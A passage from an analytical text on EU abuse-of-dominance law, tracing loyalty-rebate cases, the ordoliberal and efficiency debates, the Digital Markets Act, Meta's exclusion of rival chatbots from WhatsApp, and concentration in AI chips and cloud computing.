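By the time the Commission won the British Airways case, it had begun to doubt the rules it was enforcing. It appointed its first chief competition economist in 2003. In July 2005 a group of academic economists advised it to judge a dominant firm's conduct by its effect on consumers, whatever its form. A discussion paper followed that December. The Commission agreed final guidance in December 2008 and published it in February 2009.

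Under the priorities in the guidance paper, the Commission would normally act against a dominant firm's pricing only if the pricing could shut out an equally efficient competitor. Posner had proposed a similar standard in the 1970s. Akman, Fumagalli and Motta (2025), in *EC Draft Guidelines on Art 102*, recall that the Commission promised "greater clarity and predictability" about which cases it would pursue. The guidance paper could not change the law, because only the Court can say what the treaty means.

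### One rebate under two rules

Suppose a dominant firm charges 10 per unit and a customer needs 100 units. If the customer buys all 100 from the firm, it gets 10 per cent off the whole order and pays 900 instead of 1,000. A rival can compete for only 20 of the units, perhaps because it has too little capacity or because the customer's buyers insist on the leading brand for the rest.

If the customer moves those 20 units to the rival, it loses the rebate and pays the dominant firm 800 for the other 80. For the customer to be no worse off, the rival must supply its 20 units for 100 altogether, or 5 each. The dominant firm charges an average of 9, but the effective price that the rival has to meet is the list price minus the lost rebate spread over the units it can win:

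10 − (100 ÷ 20) = 5

A rival whose unit cost is 6 would lose 1 on every unit, so it cannot match the offer.

Under a rule based on the form of the rebate, as in *Hoffmann-La Roche*, the dominant firm loses once the Commission shows that the discount depends on the customer buying everything from it. The Commission does not have to examine the costs of the dominant firm or its rivals.

A cost test compares the effective price of 5 with the dominant firm's own unit cost, because it protects only rivals that are as efficient as the firm. If the firm's unit cost is 6, the rebate fails the test. The firm earns 900 − 600 = 300 by selling all 100 units with the rebate, but would earn 800 − 480 = 320 by selling only 80 at the full price. It gives up 20 to keep the rival out, which would make sense only if it expected to gain from the rival's absence. If its unit cost is 4, it earns 500 on 100 units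 and 480 on 80, so the rebate raises its profit. An equally efficient rival could match a price of 5, so the rebate is lawful, although the actual rival still loses the business.

The outcome also depends on how many units the rival can compete for, a number that no one observes directly.

| Units the rival can compete for | Effective price per unit | Result if the dominant firm's unit cost is 6 |
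|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | Below cost |
| 20 | 5 | Below cost |
| 25 | 6 | Equal to cost |
| 40 | 7.50 | Above cost |
| 100 | 9 | Above cost |

The firm fails the test if an estimated 20 units are open to competition, but passes if the estimate is 30. The result also depends on the design of the discount. If the 10 per cent came off only the last 20 units, the rival would have to match a price of 9, which it could do comfortably.

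### Post Danmark and Intel

The Court first moved clearly towards the efficiency approach in March 2012, in a case about leaflet delivery. In 2003 Post Danmark, the Danish postal company, had won the leaflet business of three supermarket groups from its main competitor. The price it offered one of them, Coop, covered the extra cost of the service but not a full share of the company's overheads. The Court held that such a price was not abusive merely because it was below average total cost. It explained that competition on the merits may by definition drive out less efficient competitors, so a rival's departure does not prove an abuse.

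A second Danish case, decided in 2015, limited this principle. Post Danmark had given rebates of 6 to 16 per cent on bulk mail, calculated on a customer's total purchases for the year, and its only serious rival had left the market. Post Danmark carried about 95 per cent of this mail and had a legal monopoly over more than 70 per cent of the market. The Court saw no need for a cost test because no equally efficient rival could have emerged under these conditions. It added that even a less efficient rival might put useful pressure on the dominant firm. An ordoliberal could accept this judgment more easily than the 2012 one.

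In May 2009 the Commission fined Intel 1.06 billion euros, mainly for giving Dell, HP, NEC and Lenovo rebates that depended on their buying all or nearly all of certain computer processors from it. AMD was the only other significant maker. The Commission had prepared the case while writing its guidance, and Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Rewarding Loyalty* (2017) describes how the Commission argued on two grounds. It treated the rebates as unlawful in themselves, and it also ran a cost test and concluded that an equally efficient competitor could not have matched them.

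In 2014 the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, held that the cost test was unnecessary because loyalty rebates were by their nature capable of restricting competition. Many commentators attacked the ruling, but *Beyond the 'more economics-based approach'* (2016) calls it legally "uneventful" because the judges had simply followed *Hoffmann-La Roche*.

The Court of Justice set aside the General Court's ruling on 6 September 2017. It kept the presumption against loyalty rebates but changed what happens when the firm disputes it. Mondaq's *Intel judgment of CJEU (C-413/14 P)* explains that if a dominant firm offers evidence that its rebates could not restrict competition, the Commission must examine that evidence and consider how dominant the firm is, the rebates' market coverage, duration and size, and whether the firm had a strategy to exclude equally efficient rivals. Since the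 Commission had relied on a cost test, the General Court had to examine Intel's objections to that test.

In 2022 the General Court found mistakes in the test, including in the Commission's estimates of how much of the computer makers' demand AMD could compete for. That share decides the result in the worked example above. The court annulled the finding on the rebates along with the fine, and the Court of Justice upheld the annulment in October 2024. Fifteen years after the original decision, no court had finally established whether the rebates were lawful, because the Commission had failed to prove its case.

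### The argument over efficiency

Supporters of the efficiency approach welcomed these changes because they thought the older cases condemned too many good bargains. In the example, a dominant firm with a unit cost of 4 offers a discount that saves its customer 100 and that an equally efficient rival could match, but a rule against loyalty rebates forbids it. Frank Easterbrook, a Chicago scholar who later became a judge, argued that courts should worry more about wrongly condemning a practice than about wrongly allowing one. He thought a bad precedent binds every firm for years, whereas a monopoly's high profits attract new competitors.

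The other complaints are that the case law is vague and that it protects competitors. Phrases like "normal competition" and "special responsibility" give a sales manager at a dominant firm little guidance. If judges don't ask whether the excluded rival was efficient, they may protect inefficient firms at their customers' expense. British Airways lost its case even though its rivals were growing.

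Ordoliberals reply that the cost test is harder to predict than the rule it replaced. A firm knows whether it has made a discount depend on exclusivity, and can remove the condition. It also knows its own costs, which is one reason economists like the test, but it can only guess how many units a rival might win from each customer. *Intel* supports this reply, because even the Commission's specialists could not produce a calculation that held up in court. But the reply is a good defence only of the simple rule in *Hoffmann-La Roche*, because *Michelin* and *British Airways* depended on all the circumstances, which gave firms neither a clear rule nor a calculation.

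Their deeper reply is that power is a harm in itself. In the example, the firm doesn't need to offer the best price on the 20 units open to competition, because it threatens to withdraw the discount on the 80 units that the customer has to buy from it anyway. The customer saves money this year, but the firm decides whether the discount continues, and a rival that might have cut its unit cost from 6 to 4 by growing never gets the chance. A cost test based on the dominant firm's present costs treats that rival as inefficient and doesn't protect it.

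Which side is right depends mostly on how easily new competitors can enter. Easterbrook's argument is convincing where entry is easy, since a mistake by the authorities then does more harm than a mistake by the market. It is much less convincing for processors, where a newcomer needs years of engineering and enormous investment before it can sell anything. The ordoliberal argument that power is harmful does not give courts a way to decide which uses of it to forbid, and without some test of effects a judge could condemn almost any discount that a large firm offers.

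### Was EU law ever ordoliberal?

Many accounts assume that EU law began as ordoliberal and later adopted the Chicago School's approach. Picht and Molestina (2015) note in *Conditional rebate schemes* that scholars have often linked the strict treatment of rebates to German ordoliberalism. In *Regulating Tech Titans*, Massarotto (2026) also traces Europe's formal approach to competition, up to the Digital Markets Act, to ordoliberalism.

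The American legal scholar David Gerber made the classic case for ordoliberal influence on EU competition law in *Constitutionalizing the Economy* (1994) and in a later history of European competition law. He relied largely on the people involved and on similarities between ideas. Walter Hallstein, the first president of the Commission, was a German lawyer sympathetic to ordoliberal thought. Hans von der Groeben helped write the 1956 report that served as the starting point for the treaty negotiations, and then became the first competition commissioner. Ernst-Joachim Mestmäcker, a pupil of Böhm, advised the Commission in the 1960s. Gerber also thought a ban on abuse of dominance came more naturally from German debates than from American law.

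Pinar Akman studied the record of the negotiations for *Searching for the Long-Lost Soul of Article 82EC* (2009). She found that the drafters mainly wanted more efficient production and worried about dominant firms exploiting their customers. Ordoliberals were one influence among several, so she rejected the idea that Article 82's ordoliberal origins could justify protecting competitors. The text of Article 82 gives her some support, because it forbids only the abuse of dominance, and Eucken thought such a ban was not enough.

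The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Akman's evidence concerns what governments agreed in 1957, while the ordoliberal features of the case law date from 1973 and later. Continental Can's lawyers argued that nothing in the preparatory work extended the article to the growth of dominant positions, but the argument did not persuade the judges. If ordoliberalism influenced EU law, it did so mostly through the officials who brought the cases and the judges who decided them.

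Anselm Küsters tested the question on a larger scale in his doctorate, using text mining, in which a computer looks for patterns of words, on thousands of legal documents. He found that terms such as "freedom of competition", "market structure" and competition on the merits recurred in European competition law for decades, until the language of economic efficiency replaced them almost abruptly in the 2000s. He concludes that intellectual fashions, as well as better arguments, can change the law.

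His result is good evidence that the language changed, and it fits the dates of the Commission's reform, but it is weaker evidence of where the earlier language came from. American economists at Harvard also wrote about market structure in the 1950s, and a word count cannot separate their influence from Freiburg's. The ordoliberals' own vocabulary also changed gradually, as Küsters found when he analysed the yearbook *ORDO* from 1948 to 2014, so there is no fixed ordoliberal language to compare the law with. Old terms also returned in the Commission's 2026 guidelines, which refer to "an effective structure of competition" and make competition on the merits their central idea, though they often use a cost test to apply it.

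Stones questions the contrast with Chicago, arguing that it comes from comparing ordoliberals of the 1930s and 1940s with Chicago scholars of the 1950s and later. In 1934 Henry Simons, then the leading Chicago writer on monopoly, wanted to dismantle giant corporations and let a federal agency limit the size of firms in each industry. He did not expect most firms to need more than 5 per cent of their market. A German student in the 1950s saw little difference between Eucken's writings and Simons's old lecture notes. Aaron Director, who taught the next Chicago generation, came to accept large firms at about the same time as Böhm.

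This is convincing about the size of firms, which is Stones's subject, but it explains less about the law on how dominant firms behave. US courts condemn prices below cost only with proof that the firm could later recover its losses, while EU courts don't require that proof. Even if the two schools had come to similar views on firm size, the two bodies of law still differed on power, and the 2009 reform only narrowed the gap.

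### The guidelines of 2026

The Commission began to retreat from the 2009 paper in March 2023, when it amended its priorities. It published draft guidelines on 1 August 2024 and held a workshop on them in February 2025. On 3 September 2026 it adopted the final version and withdrew the 2009 paper, according to its *Application of Article 102 TFEU*. White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines* describes the final version as a middle course. According to the firm, it relies much less on presumptions against dominant firms than the 2024 draft, which drew heavy criticism, but still departs from the more economic approach.

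Under the guidelines, the Commission can rely on harm to the structure of competition and does not have to show direct harm to consumers. Competition on the merits may still drive out less efficient rivals, as in *Post Danmark*. The Commission presumes that exclusive dealing harms competition, but the firm can try to prove otherwise. For most other monetary rebates, the Commission normally applies a cost test.

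The rebate in the worked example could fall under either approach. If the contract says that the customer must buy everything from the dominant firm, the presumption applies. The firm could answer that the arrangement covers few customers or lasts only a short time, or submit its own cost test. If the contract merely sets a threshold of 100 units, which happens to be all the customer needs, the Commission will in principle treat it as exclusive only if it has evidence that the firm intended it to be. Otherwise, it would normally compare the effective price of 5 with the firm's costs. A price above the long-run cost of the units, including the cost of developing the product, clears the firm. The firm's intention therefore matters a good deal, although the Court has called abuse an objective concept since 1979.

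Teresa Ribera, the commissioner responsible, said the guidelines would bring "clarity and predictability" (The Brussels Times, *New EU guidelines reshape battlefield for monopolies and fair competition*, 2026). The Commission promised nearly the same in 2009. In *Competing Too Well*, Abbott (2026) objects that the Commission still has considerable room to decide when vigorous competition becomes unlawful. An ordoliberal has reason to share this worry. The Commission has the most discretion in digital markets, where it may disregard the equally efficient competitor altogether if access to data or network effects (a product's value rising with its number of users) keep newcomers out. It bases this partly on the Court's *Google Android* judgment of July 2026.

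## Google Android, WhatsApp and the Digital Markets Act

In older dominance cases, a firm usually tried to control what its customers bought. Technology companies often give their products away and earn money from the users those products attract, so much of their power lies in deciding which search engine, app or chatbot people see first. The European Commission can respond by bringing a case for abuse of dominance or by applying the Digital Markets Act, a 2022 law that imposes fixed duties on the largest platforms. In 2025, a dispute over chatbots on WhatsApp raised the question of which of the two applies to AI.

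### Google's conditions for Android

Google lets phone makers use its Android operating system for free. In July 2018 the Commission decided that Google had used licences and payments connected with Android to protect its search engine, and fined it 4.34 billion euros. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Google Android* (2026), a press release on the final judgment, describes three kinds of agreement. Phone makers that wanted the Play Store, Google's app store, also had to pre-install Google Search and the Chrome browser. To get the licences for the Play Store and Search, they had to promise not to sell any device running a version of Android that Google had not approved. Google also shared advertising revenue with phone makers and network operators on condition that they pre-installed no rival search service on an agreed range of devices.

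Phone makers' promise not to sell devices running unapproved versions of Android worked much like the loyalty rebates in *Hoffmann-La Roche*. Few makers could sell a phone in Europe without the Play Store, and a maker that tried a rival version of Android on one model risked losing the store on all its others. Phone makers had no realistic alternative, so Google had power over them in Böhm's sense.

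Google's power over users is harder to establish. Anyone could download another search app in a few seconds, and Google argued that people used its search engine because they liked it. When the Commission announced its decision, it said that more than 95 per cent of searches on Android phones in 2016 went through Google, compared with fewer than 25 per cent on Windows phones, which came with Microsoft's Bing. This is striking evidence that defaults matter, although the few people who bought Windows phones may have liked Microsoft's products more than most people do.

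In September 2022 the General Court upheld most of the decision. It annulled the part about revenue sharing, where the Commission had again made mistakes in a cost test like the one in *Intel*, and cut the fine to 4.125 billion euros. The Court of Justice dismissed Google's appeal on 2 July 2026. It accepted that users have a "status quo bias" towards apps they find on a new phone. It also held that, given the characteristics of these digital markets, the Commission could prove the abuse without showing that Google's conditions would shut out an equally efficient competitor.

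The Court left Google to bear the uncertainty about why people used its search engine. The Commission did not have to work out what would have happened without the agreements, and Google had not shown that users' preferences or the quality of its services alone explained their behaviour. A supporter of the efficiency approach can fairly object that this would be hard for anyone to show. An ordoliberal would reply that Google created the uncertainty through its agreements, and that a dominant firm's special responsibility includes bearing it.

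The remedy did not settle the argument. After the 2018 decision, Google let phone makers pay to license the Play Store without Search and Chrome, and later offered new Android users in Europe a choice of search engines. Its share of mobile search in Europe stayed above 90 per cent. Users may have preferred Google, or their habits may have formed before they had a choice. The appeal ended eight years after the decision, a long time in a market that depends on habit.

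### Search engines and democracy

In one passage, the General Court's 2022 judgment also goes beyond the usual concerns of competition law. The court discussed search services that protect privacy or serve particular European languages, and whose growth Google's conduct had held back. It found that users had an interest in having more than one source of information on the internet. It reasoned that rival search services encouraged innovation and were also necessary to ensure plurality in a democratic society.

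This is close to the Freiburg idea that market structure affects the political order. It also updates the idea, because the danger no longer depends on an owner financing a party or a state taking over a cartel. A company that supplies nearly everyone's search results can unintentionally influence what a society knows.

But the passage has limited legal weight. The court used it to support a finding that Google's conduct harmed consumers, and did not make plurality a separate legal test. The Court of Justice's 2026 press release mentions barriers to entry and status quo bias but not plurality. The case also did not depend on evidence that Google had slanted its results for political ends. The plurality argument could become more important for chatbots, which often give one answer instead of a page of links and can be effective at changing opinions.

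### Android Auto and the duty to open a platform

The Android agreements restricted what phone makers could do. On 25 February 2025, the Court of Justice answered the harder question of whether a dominant firm must let another company onto its platform. The case concerned Android Auto, which shows phone apps on a car's screen.

Enel X Italia, part of the Italian energy group Enel, had an app, JuicePass, for finding and booking electric car charging points. In 2018 it asked Google to make the app work with Android Auto. Google refused, saying that it had templates only for media and messaging apps and that building a new one would take resources and raise security questions. Google Maps, which could also show charging points, was available on Android Auto. The Italian Competition Authority fined Google just over 102 million euros in 2021, and the Italian court hearing the appeal asked the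 Court of Justice to interpret the treaty.

Google relied on *Bronner*, a 1998 judgment. A small Austrian newspaper publisher had wanted to use a larger rival's home-delivery network, and the Court held that the rival's refusal would be an abuse only if the service was indispensable and the refusal was likely to eliminate all competition from the publisher. JuicePass would not have met this test, because drivers could use it on their phones and its user base had grown.

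The Court decided that *Bronner* did not apply. The newspaper had built its delivery network for itself, whereas Google had built Android Auto so that outside developers could put their apps on it. Refusing access to such a platform can be an abuse even if the app can survive without it, as long as access would make the app more attractive to consumers. The firm may still refuse if opening the platform would endanger its security or be technically impossible. If the firm only needs to build a template, it must do so within a reasonable time and may ask for an appropriate payment.

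An ordoliberal would find this sensible, since a firm that opens its platform to everyone and then excludes a competitor is blocking a rival instead of serving customers better. But the judgment may lead companies to keep new platforms closed, because a company that opens its platform loses the protection of *Bronner* and takes on a duty that may be hard to end.

### How the Digital Markets Act works

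The Act replaces much of this case-by-case reasoning with rules. It covers ten kinds of "core platform service", including search engines, app marketplaces, operating systems, messaging services, virtual assistants and cloud computing. The Commission designates a company as a gatekeeper for a particular service, and the company then has six months to comply with the Act's obligations for that service.

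The Act presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets certain thresholds. The company must have had an annual turnover in the EU of at least 7.5 billion euros in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least 75 billion euros in the last one, and must offer the same service in at least three member states. The service must also have had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in each of the last three years. The company can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also designate a company as a gatekeeper if it falls short of these thresholds but an investigation shows that businesses depend on its service to reach their customers.

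Most of the Act's obligations address practices the Commission had already encountered in individual cases. A gatekeeper must let users remove pre-installed apps and change default settings, and must show them a choice of browsers and search engines on its operating system. It may not rank its own products above those of rivals, or combine personal data from different services without the user's consent. The Commission does not have to show that a breach harmed anyone.

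| | Abuse of dominance (Article 102) | Digital Markets Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Any firm that the authority shows to be dominant in a defined market | Firms that the Commission has designated, for each designated service |
| What the authority must show | Conduct capable of restricting competition | A breach of a listed obligation |
| Can the firm plead efficiency? | Yes | No, though it can seek narrow exemptions, for instance on grounds of public security |
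| Largest fine | 10 per cent of worldwide turnover | 10 per cent, or 20 per cent for a repeated breach |

The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) reports that by April 2026 there were seven gatekeepers with 23 designated services. The gatekeepers were Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. The Commission had opened seven proceedings for non-compliance. Two ended in fines for Apple and Meta, one closed after Apple changed its practices, and four were still open.

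According to the review, makers of browsers that compete with the gatekeepers' own have reported a surge in use since the choice screens appeared. More than 40 companies have built services on the new rights to move data. These signs are encouraging but are mostly examples, and the Commission is assessing a law that it enforces itself. At the time, gatekeepers had been required to comply fully for only two years.

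### Is the Act ordoliberal?

Massarotto argues that the Digital Markets Act is ordoliberal. She identifies four core features of the Act: a larger role for government in regulating markets, a focus on big firms, a legal framework based on formal rules, and the aims of fairness and contestability. She finds all four in ordoliberal thought and none in the American tradition, and concludes that copying the Act into US law would be like "forcing a square peg into a round hole". In a 2023 study of the Act from an ordoliberal standpoint, Wörsdörfer broadly welcomes it but wants it to go further.

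Much of this is persuasive. The Act prevents harm instead of waiting for an abuse, as Eucken wanted, and firms can know in advance what they must not do. The rules apply whether or not an official thinks a practice is harmful, which leaves less room for the bargaining over effects that took 15 years in *Intel*.

The comparison is weaker where Massarotto says that the Act regulates companies because they are big. Böhm did not equate size with power. The Act's numerical thresholds roughly measure how many people and businesses depend on a service, and a firm that meets them can still argue that its service is not a gateway. The Commission can also designate a service that falls below the thresholds. Both provisions bring the Act closer to Böhm's idea of power, but they also bring back the official discretion that fixed rules are supposed to limit.

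Enforcement of the Act is much less ordoliberal than its text. The Commission's main method is what it calls constant regulatory dialogue, in which officials discuss compliance with each gatekeeper, often in private. In complex cases it opens "specification" proceedings and tells one company in detail how to change its product. This is process policy in Eucken's sense. The review records strong calls for more transparency about it.

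The Commission is also a political body with responsibility for trade negotiations. In its response to the review, the campaign group Open Markets Institute referred to reports that the Commission was delaying decisions under the Act for fear of retaliation by the Trump administration. Even a well-drafted rule does little if its enforcer can stop enforcing it in exchange for a deal on tariffs. If the reports are right, they illustrate why Eucken wanted a monopoly office that answers to no ministry.

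### Meta's ban on rival chatbots

In March 2025 Meta added its chatbot, Meta AI, to WhatsApp in Italy without users asking for it, and placed it prominently on the screen and in the search bar. The Italian Competition Authority (2025) opened an investigation in July because it suspected that Meta was moving its WhatsApp customers into a new market "not through merit-based competition", but by imposing the chatbot on them. The authority also saw a risk of lock-in, because Meta AI's answers seemed to become more useful as it learned about a user.

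Other chatbots were also available on WhatsApp through the WhatsApp Business API, which companies use to connect their own systems to the app, for instance to confirm a booking or answer a customer's question. People could message ChatGPT, Perplexity, or assistants from smaller companies such as Luzia and Poke, much as they would message a friend.

On 15 October 2025 Meta changed the terms of the interface to exclude companies offering general-purpose AI assistants. New assistants could not join from that date, and those already on WhatsApp had to leave by 15 January 2026. Other businesses, such as travel agents and shops, could stay and still use AI to answer customers. This left Meta AI as the only general-purpose assistant on WhatsApp.

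The Italian Competition Authority added the new terms to its case in November and on 24 December ordered Meta to suspend them. It explained in its press release, *Meta AI* (2025), that Meta's conduct might limit market access and technical development in chatbot services, harming consumers, and could do serious and irreparable harm to competition during the investigation. A month earlier, it had argued that the harm would be hard to undo because consumers rarely change their habits. This is the same status quo bias as in *Google Android*, but the Italian authority acted on it in time to prevent the habits from forming.

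The European Commission opened its own investigation in December 2025. After it set out its objections early in 2026, Meta let the chatbots back in on 4 March, but for a fee. The Commission decided that the fee had the same effect as the ban. On 9 June it ordered Meta to restore, within five working days, the free access that had existed before 15 October 2025. Its legal reasoning, set out in *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), was that Meta appeared to have dominated consumer messaging apps in the European Economic Area since at least January 2023, and to have abused this position by refusing access to infrastructure "developed for and previously open to third parties".

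That phrase is close to the rule in *Android Auto*. The Commission did not have to show that chatbots cannot exist without WhatsApp, because Meta had built the interface for other companies to use. An interim order also requires less proof than a final one. The Commission must find an infringement at first sight and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. It still has to decide whether Meta broke the law.

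The Commission has used this power only twice since the present procedural rules took effect in 2004, the other time against the chip maker Broadcom in 2019. Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, explained in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026) that the Commission used it here because the market could have "tipped" towards one provider by the end of a normal investigation, as other digital markets had. The order lasts until the investigation ends, but no later than June 2029. If Meta does not comply, it risks daily penalties and a fine of up to 10 per cent of its annual turnover.

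Meta appealed against the WhatsApp order to the General Court in August 2026, according to its law firm, Slaughter and May. The appeal is pending. Courts have stopped an order of this kind before, when they suspended interim measures that the Commission had imposed on the data company IMS Health in 2001, according to Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants*.

### Whether the Act reaches chatbots and cloud services

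The Commission used the older law on abuse of dominance, even though WhatsApp has been a designated messaging service under the Act since 2023. According to Steptoe, this is because no obligation in the Act fits Meta's conduct. Meta must let rival messaging services exchange messages with WhatsApp, but a chatbot that people write to on WhatsApp is a business user, not a rival messaging service. The Act's duty to give business users fair terms of access covers app stores, search engines and social networks, but not messaging apps.

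The Act reaches AI indirectly, since the obligations for a designated service, such as a search engine, also cover any AI the gatekeeper builds into it. In its review, the Commission mentions talks with gatekeepers about default settings for AI services and the use of personal data to train models. In January 2026 the Commission also opened two proceedings to specify how Google must make Android work with other companies' AI services and share its search data.

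A chatbot sold as a separate product might be covered as a virtual assistant, which the Act lists among its core platform services, but the Commission had not designated any virtual assistants by the time of the April review. It said it would assess whether some AI services belong in that category and that the Act did not need amending for the time being. If the Commission did designate a leading chatbot, the gatekeeper's duties would fall on its supplier, which might be OpenAI. This would not by itself give smaller chatbots a right to use WhatsApp.

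The German government's expert commission on competition and AI called for faster action in its final report, *KI, Wettbewerb & Wettbewerbsfähigkeit* (Podszun, Bendes and colleagues, 2026), published in the same month as the review. The report recommends treating AI applications as core platform services, designating gatekeepers in the cloud sector on qualitative criteria, and adapting the Act's obligations to both. It also recommends that the European Commission finish proceedings under the Act within the one-year period the law provides for. It supports the Act's German counterpart, a 2021 provision that lets the Federal Cartel Office forbid certain practices by companies of outstanding importance across several markets.

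In June 2026 the Commission also took the preliminary view that Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, the two largest cloud services in the EU, should be gatekeepers although neither met the numerical thresholds. It designated both on 8 December, and they were the first cloud services designated under the Act. Kitson (2026) reports in *European Commission designates Microsoft and Amazon cloud services as gatekeepers under DMA* that the companies have six months to comply. It is unclear how much the designations will change, because most of the Act's obligations deal with consumer platforms. In November 2025 the Commission opened a separate investigation into whether those obligations work for cloud computing.

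The German report makes an ordoliberal-sounding distinction between regulation that makes fair and open competition possible, such as competition law and the Digital Markets Act, and regulation that serves other purposes, such as the EU's data protection law and its AI Act. The commission thinks the government should enforce the first kind firmly and simplify the second, which it considers sometimes disproportionately burdensome. But Eucken's principles also require firms to pay for damage they would otherwise push onto others, and the AI Act is the EU's main law on the safety of AI systems. A follower of Eucken therefore has no reason to treat safety rules as mere bureaucracy, although he might well object to badly designed ones.

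The commission included managers from Deutsche Telekom, SAP and Siemens, and one of its co-chairs runs Schwarz Digits, which competes with Amazon and Microsoft in cloud services. The report calls for the state to act as a guaranteed customer for European AI infrastructure and for a state investment fund of about 300 billion euros. The case for designating cloud gatekeepers doesn't depend on who makes it, but an early ordoliberal would have been suspicious of the other proposals because they create many opportunities to lobby for favours.

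### The case for Meta

Supporters of the efficiency approach can object to the WhatsApp order on the grounds that Meta AI is free, so there was no price for the exclusion to raise. They can add that an assistant in the search bar saves people the trouble of installing another app. The Italian authority saw a danger in Meta AI learning about its users, but supporters can answer that this learning also makes the assistant more useful, and that competition law risks punishing a company for improving its product.

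Meta objects to free-riding. Companies pay for some uses of the WhatsApp interface, and Meta says the Commission has decided that OpenAI and some of the world's largest companies can use a paid product for free. In a statement reported by Chan (2026) in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, the company called this "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay". Meta also argued that chatbots had strained systems it had not designed for them.

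ChatGPT has its own app and website and became the best-known chatbot without help from WhatsApp. From the standpoint of dynamic competition, Meta was the challenger in chatbots and was using its one great advantage, its messaging users, to catch up. Forcing Meta to carry ChatGPT may strengthen the leader. This is the best argument against the order. The Commission answers that the market is open to small companies as well as large ones, which addresses only part of the argument.

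Critics also warn that strict rules could keep new products out of Europe. In June 2024, Apple said it would hold back its new AI features and iPhone mirroring on Mac computers in the EU because of the Digital Markets Act. The AI features reached European iPhones at the end of March 2025, about five months after their American launch. Meta launched its social network Threads in the EU in December 2023, also about five months after its American launch, and many observers blamed the Act for the delay. Meta AI also arrived late, but mainly because of a dispute with data protection authorities over the use of people's posts for training.

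These delays show that European users sometimes wait months for new features. They are weaker evidence that the rules caused the wait, because a company that wants a law changed has an interest in blaming it, and nobody outside the company can check how much work compliance required. The argument also has little bearing on WhatsApp. Ribera pointed out that the order only requires Meta to return to what it had been doing voluntarily, which needs no new engineering.

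### Weighing the two views

The efficiency explanation of Meta's conduct does not fit the facts very well. If the load on its systems had been the problem, Meta could have limited the number of messages or charged every heavy user by usage. Instead, it excluded companies for offering a type of product that Meta had just begun to promote itself. According to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the full decision rejects the argument that technical pressure justified the exclusion. The ordoliberal idea of prevention competition, in which a firm gets ahead by blocking its rivals, describes Meta's conduct better.

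The efficiency view is more convincing about the size of the harm to large rivals. A person who wants ChatGPT can open another app on the same phone, so Meta has little power over OpenAI in Böhm's sense. It has more power over a small company such as Luzia, which started on WhatsApp and lacks a famous name to draw people to its own app. The Commission's theory of what would happen to such companies is plausible, but the order came before there could be much evidence of lost users or investment. The complaints are some evidence that access matters to these companies, and Ribera said half of the complainants were American AI companies.

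The dispute over the fee is harder for ordoliberals than the dispute over the ban. Eucken's as-if rule would require the Commission to set the price Meta would charge if it faced competition, which nobody knows. The Commission avoided this problem by going back to Meta's earlier terms. Meta accepted those terms before it decided to remove its rivals, so they are a reasonable guide, though chatbots probably generated less traffic then. Under *Android Auto*, the owner of a platform can ask for an appropriate payment, so a final decision may not keep access free.

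The ordoliberal argument about democracy mostly concerns the future. Neither authority has accused Meta of using its chatbot to influence opinion, and both rely on harm to competition. But if more people get their news and advice from an assistant inside a messaging app, the app's owner will decide whose assistant they use. A test based on price would miss this power, since all the assistants could be free.

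The order is also easy to reverse if the Commission turns out to be wrong. Meta would have carried some traffic without payment for at most three years, whereas without the order, any small chatbots that closed in the meantime would not come back. Easterbrook's worry about bad precedents has less force against a temporary order that binds one company, but it will apply fully when the Commission decides whether every dominant platform that has let chatbots in must keep them.

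## Nvidia, the cloud companies and computing power

A chatbot's maker needs computing power before it can compete for users on WhatsApp or anywhere else. Nvidia designs most of the chips, and three cloud companies own most of the data centres where customers rent them. Eucken doubted that technology makes such concentration unavoidable. Where a monopoly was unavoidable, he wanted a public office to supervise it, but both ideas are hard to apply to computing power.

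### Who controls the supply

Nvidia became known for its video game chips, called graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once, as training an AI model requires. *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets* (Küsters and Kullas, 2026) cites an estimate of 80 to 90 per cent for Nvidia's share of AI training chips. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) reports 98 per cent for early 2024, but that figure covers only data-centre GPUs, so it excludes the AI chips that Google designs for itself.

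According to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), Nvidia had revenue of 115.8 billion dollars in the quarter it reported that November, about twice as much as a year earlier. Data centres supplied about 93 per cent of this. Net income was 65.3 billion dollars, about 56 per cent of revenue.

Software helps to protect this position. Most AI developers write their programs with CUDA, a set of tools that works only with Nvidia's chips. Küsters and Kullas describe CUDA as a private standard. A lab that wants to stop using it has to rework a lot of its code. In 2024 developers noticed that Nvidia's licence also forbade users to decompile programs built with CUDA to run them on other makers' chips. Großmann-Doerth's complaint about the "self-created law" of business fits this clause fairly well, since a developer who dislikes it cannot get the same tools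 from another seller.

Amazon had 30 per cent of worldwide cloud infrastructure sales in the second quarter of 2025, Microsoft 20 and Google 13. European providers together have about 15 per cent of the European market. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) puts Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026 at about 220 billion dollars, Alphabet's at up to 205 billion and Microsoft's at about 170 billion. Meta, which builds mainly for its own use, plans up to 145 billion. If all four spend that much, the total will be about 80 per cent higher than in 2025. Küsters and Kullas add that electricity is becoming a bottleneck, because only the richest companies can reliably secure grid connections for the largest data centres.

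Nvidia's biggest customers have alternatives. Google rents out its own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and in October 2025 Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of them. Amazon and Microsoft have also designed chips, and AMD sells GPUs that compete with Nvidia's. Nvidia's power in Böhm's sense is therefore weak over Google and much stronger over a university or small lab that has written everything in CUDA and has no engineers to spare. Many of the alternatives to Nvidia also come from the cloud companies, some of which sell models in competition with their own customers.

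### Why rising costs leave fewer firms

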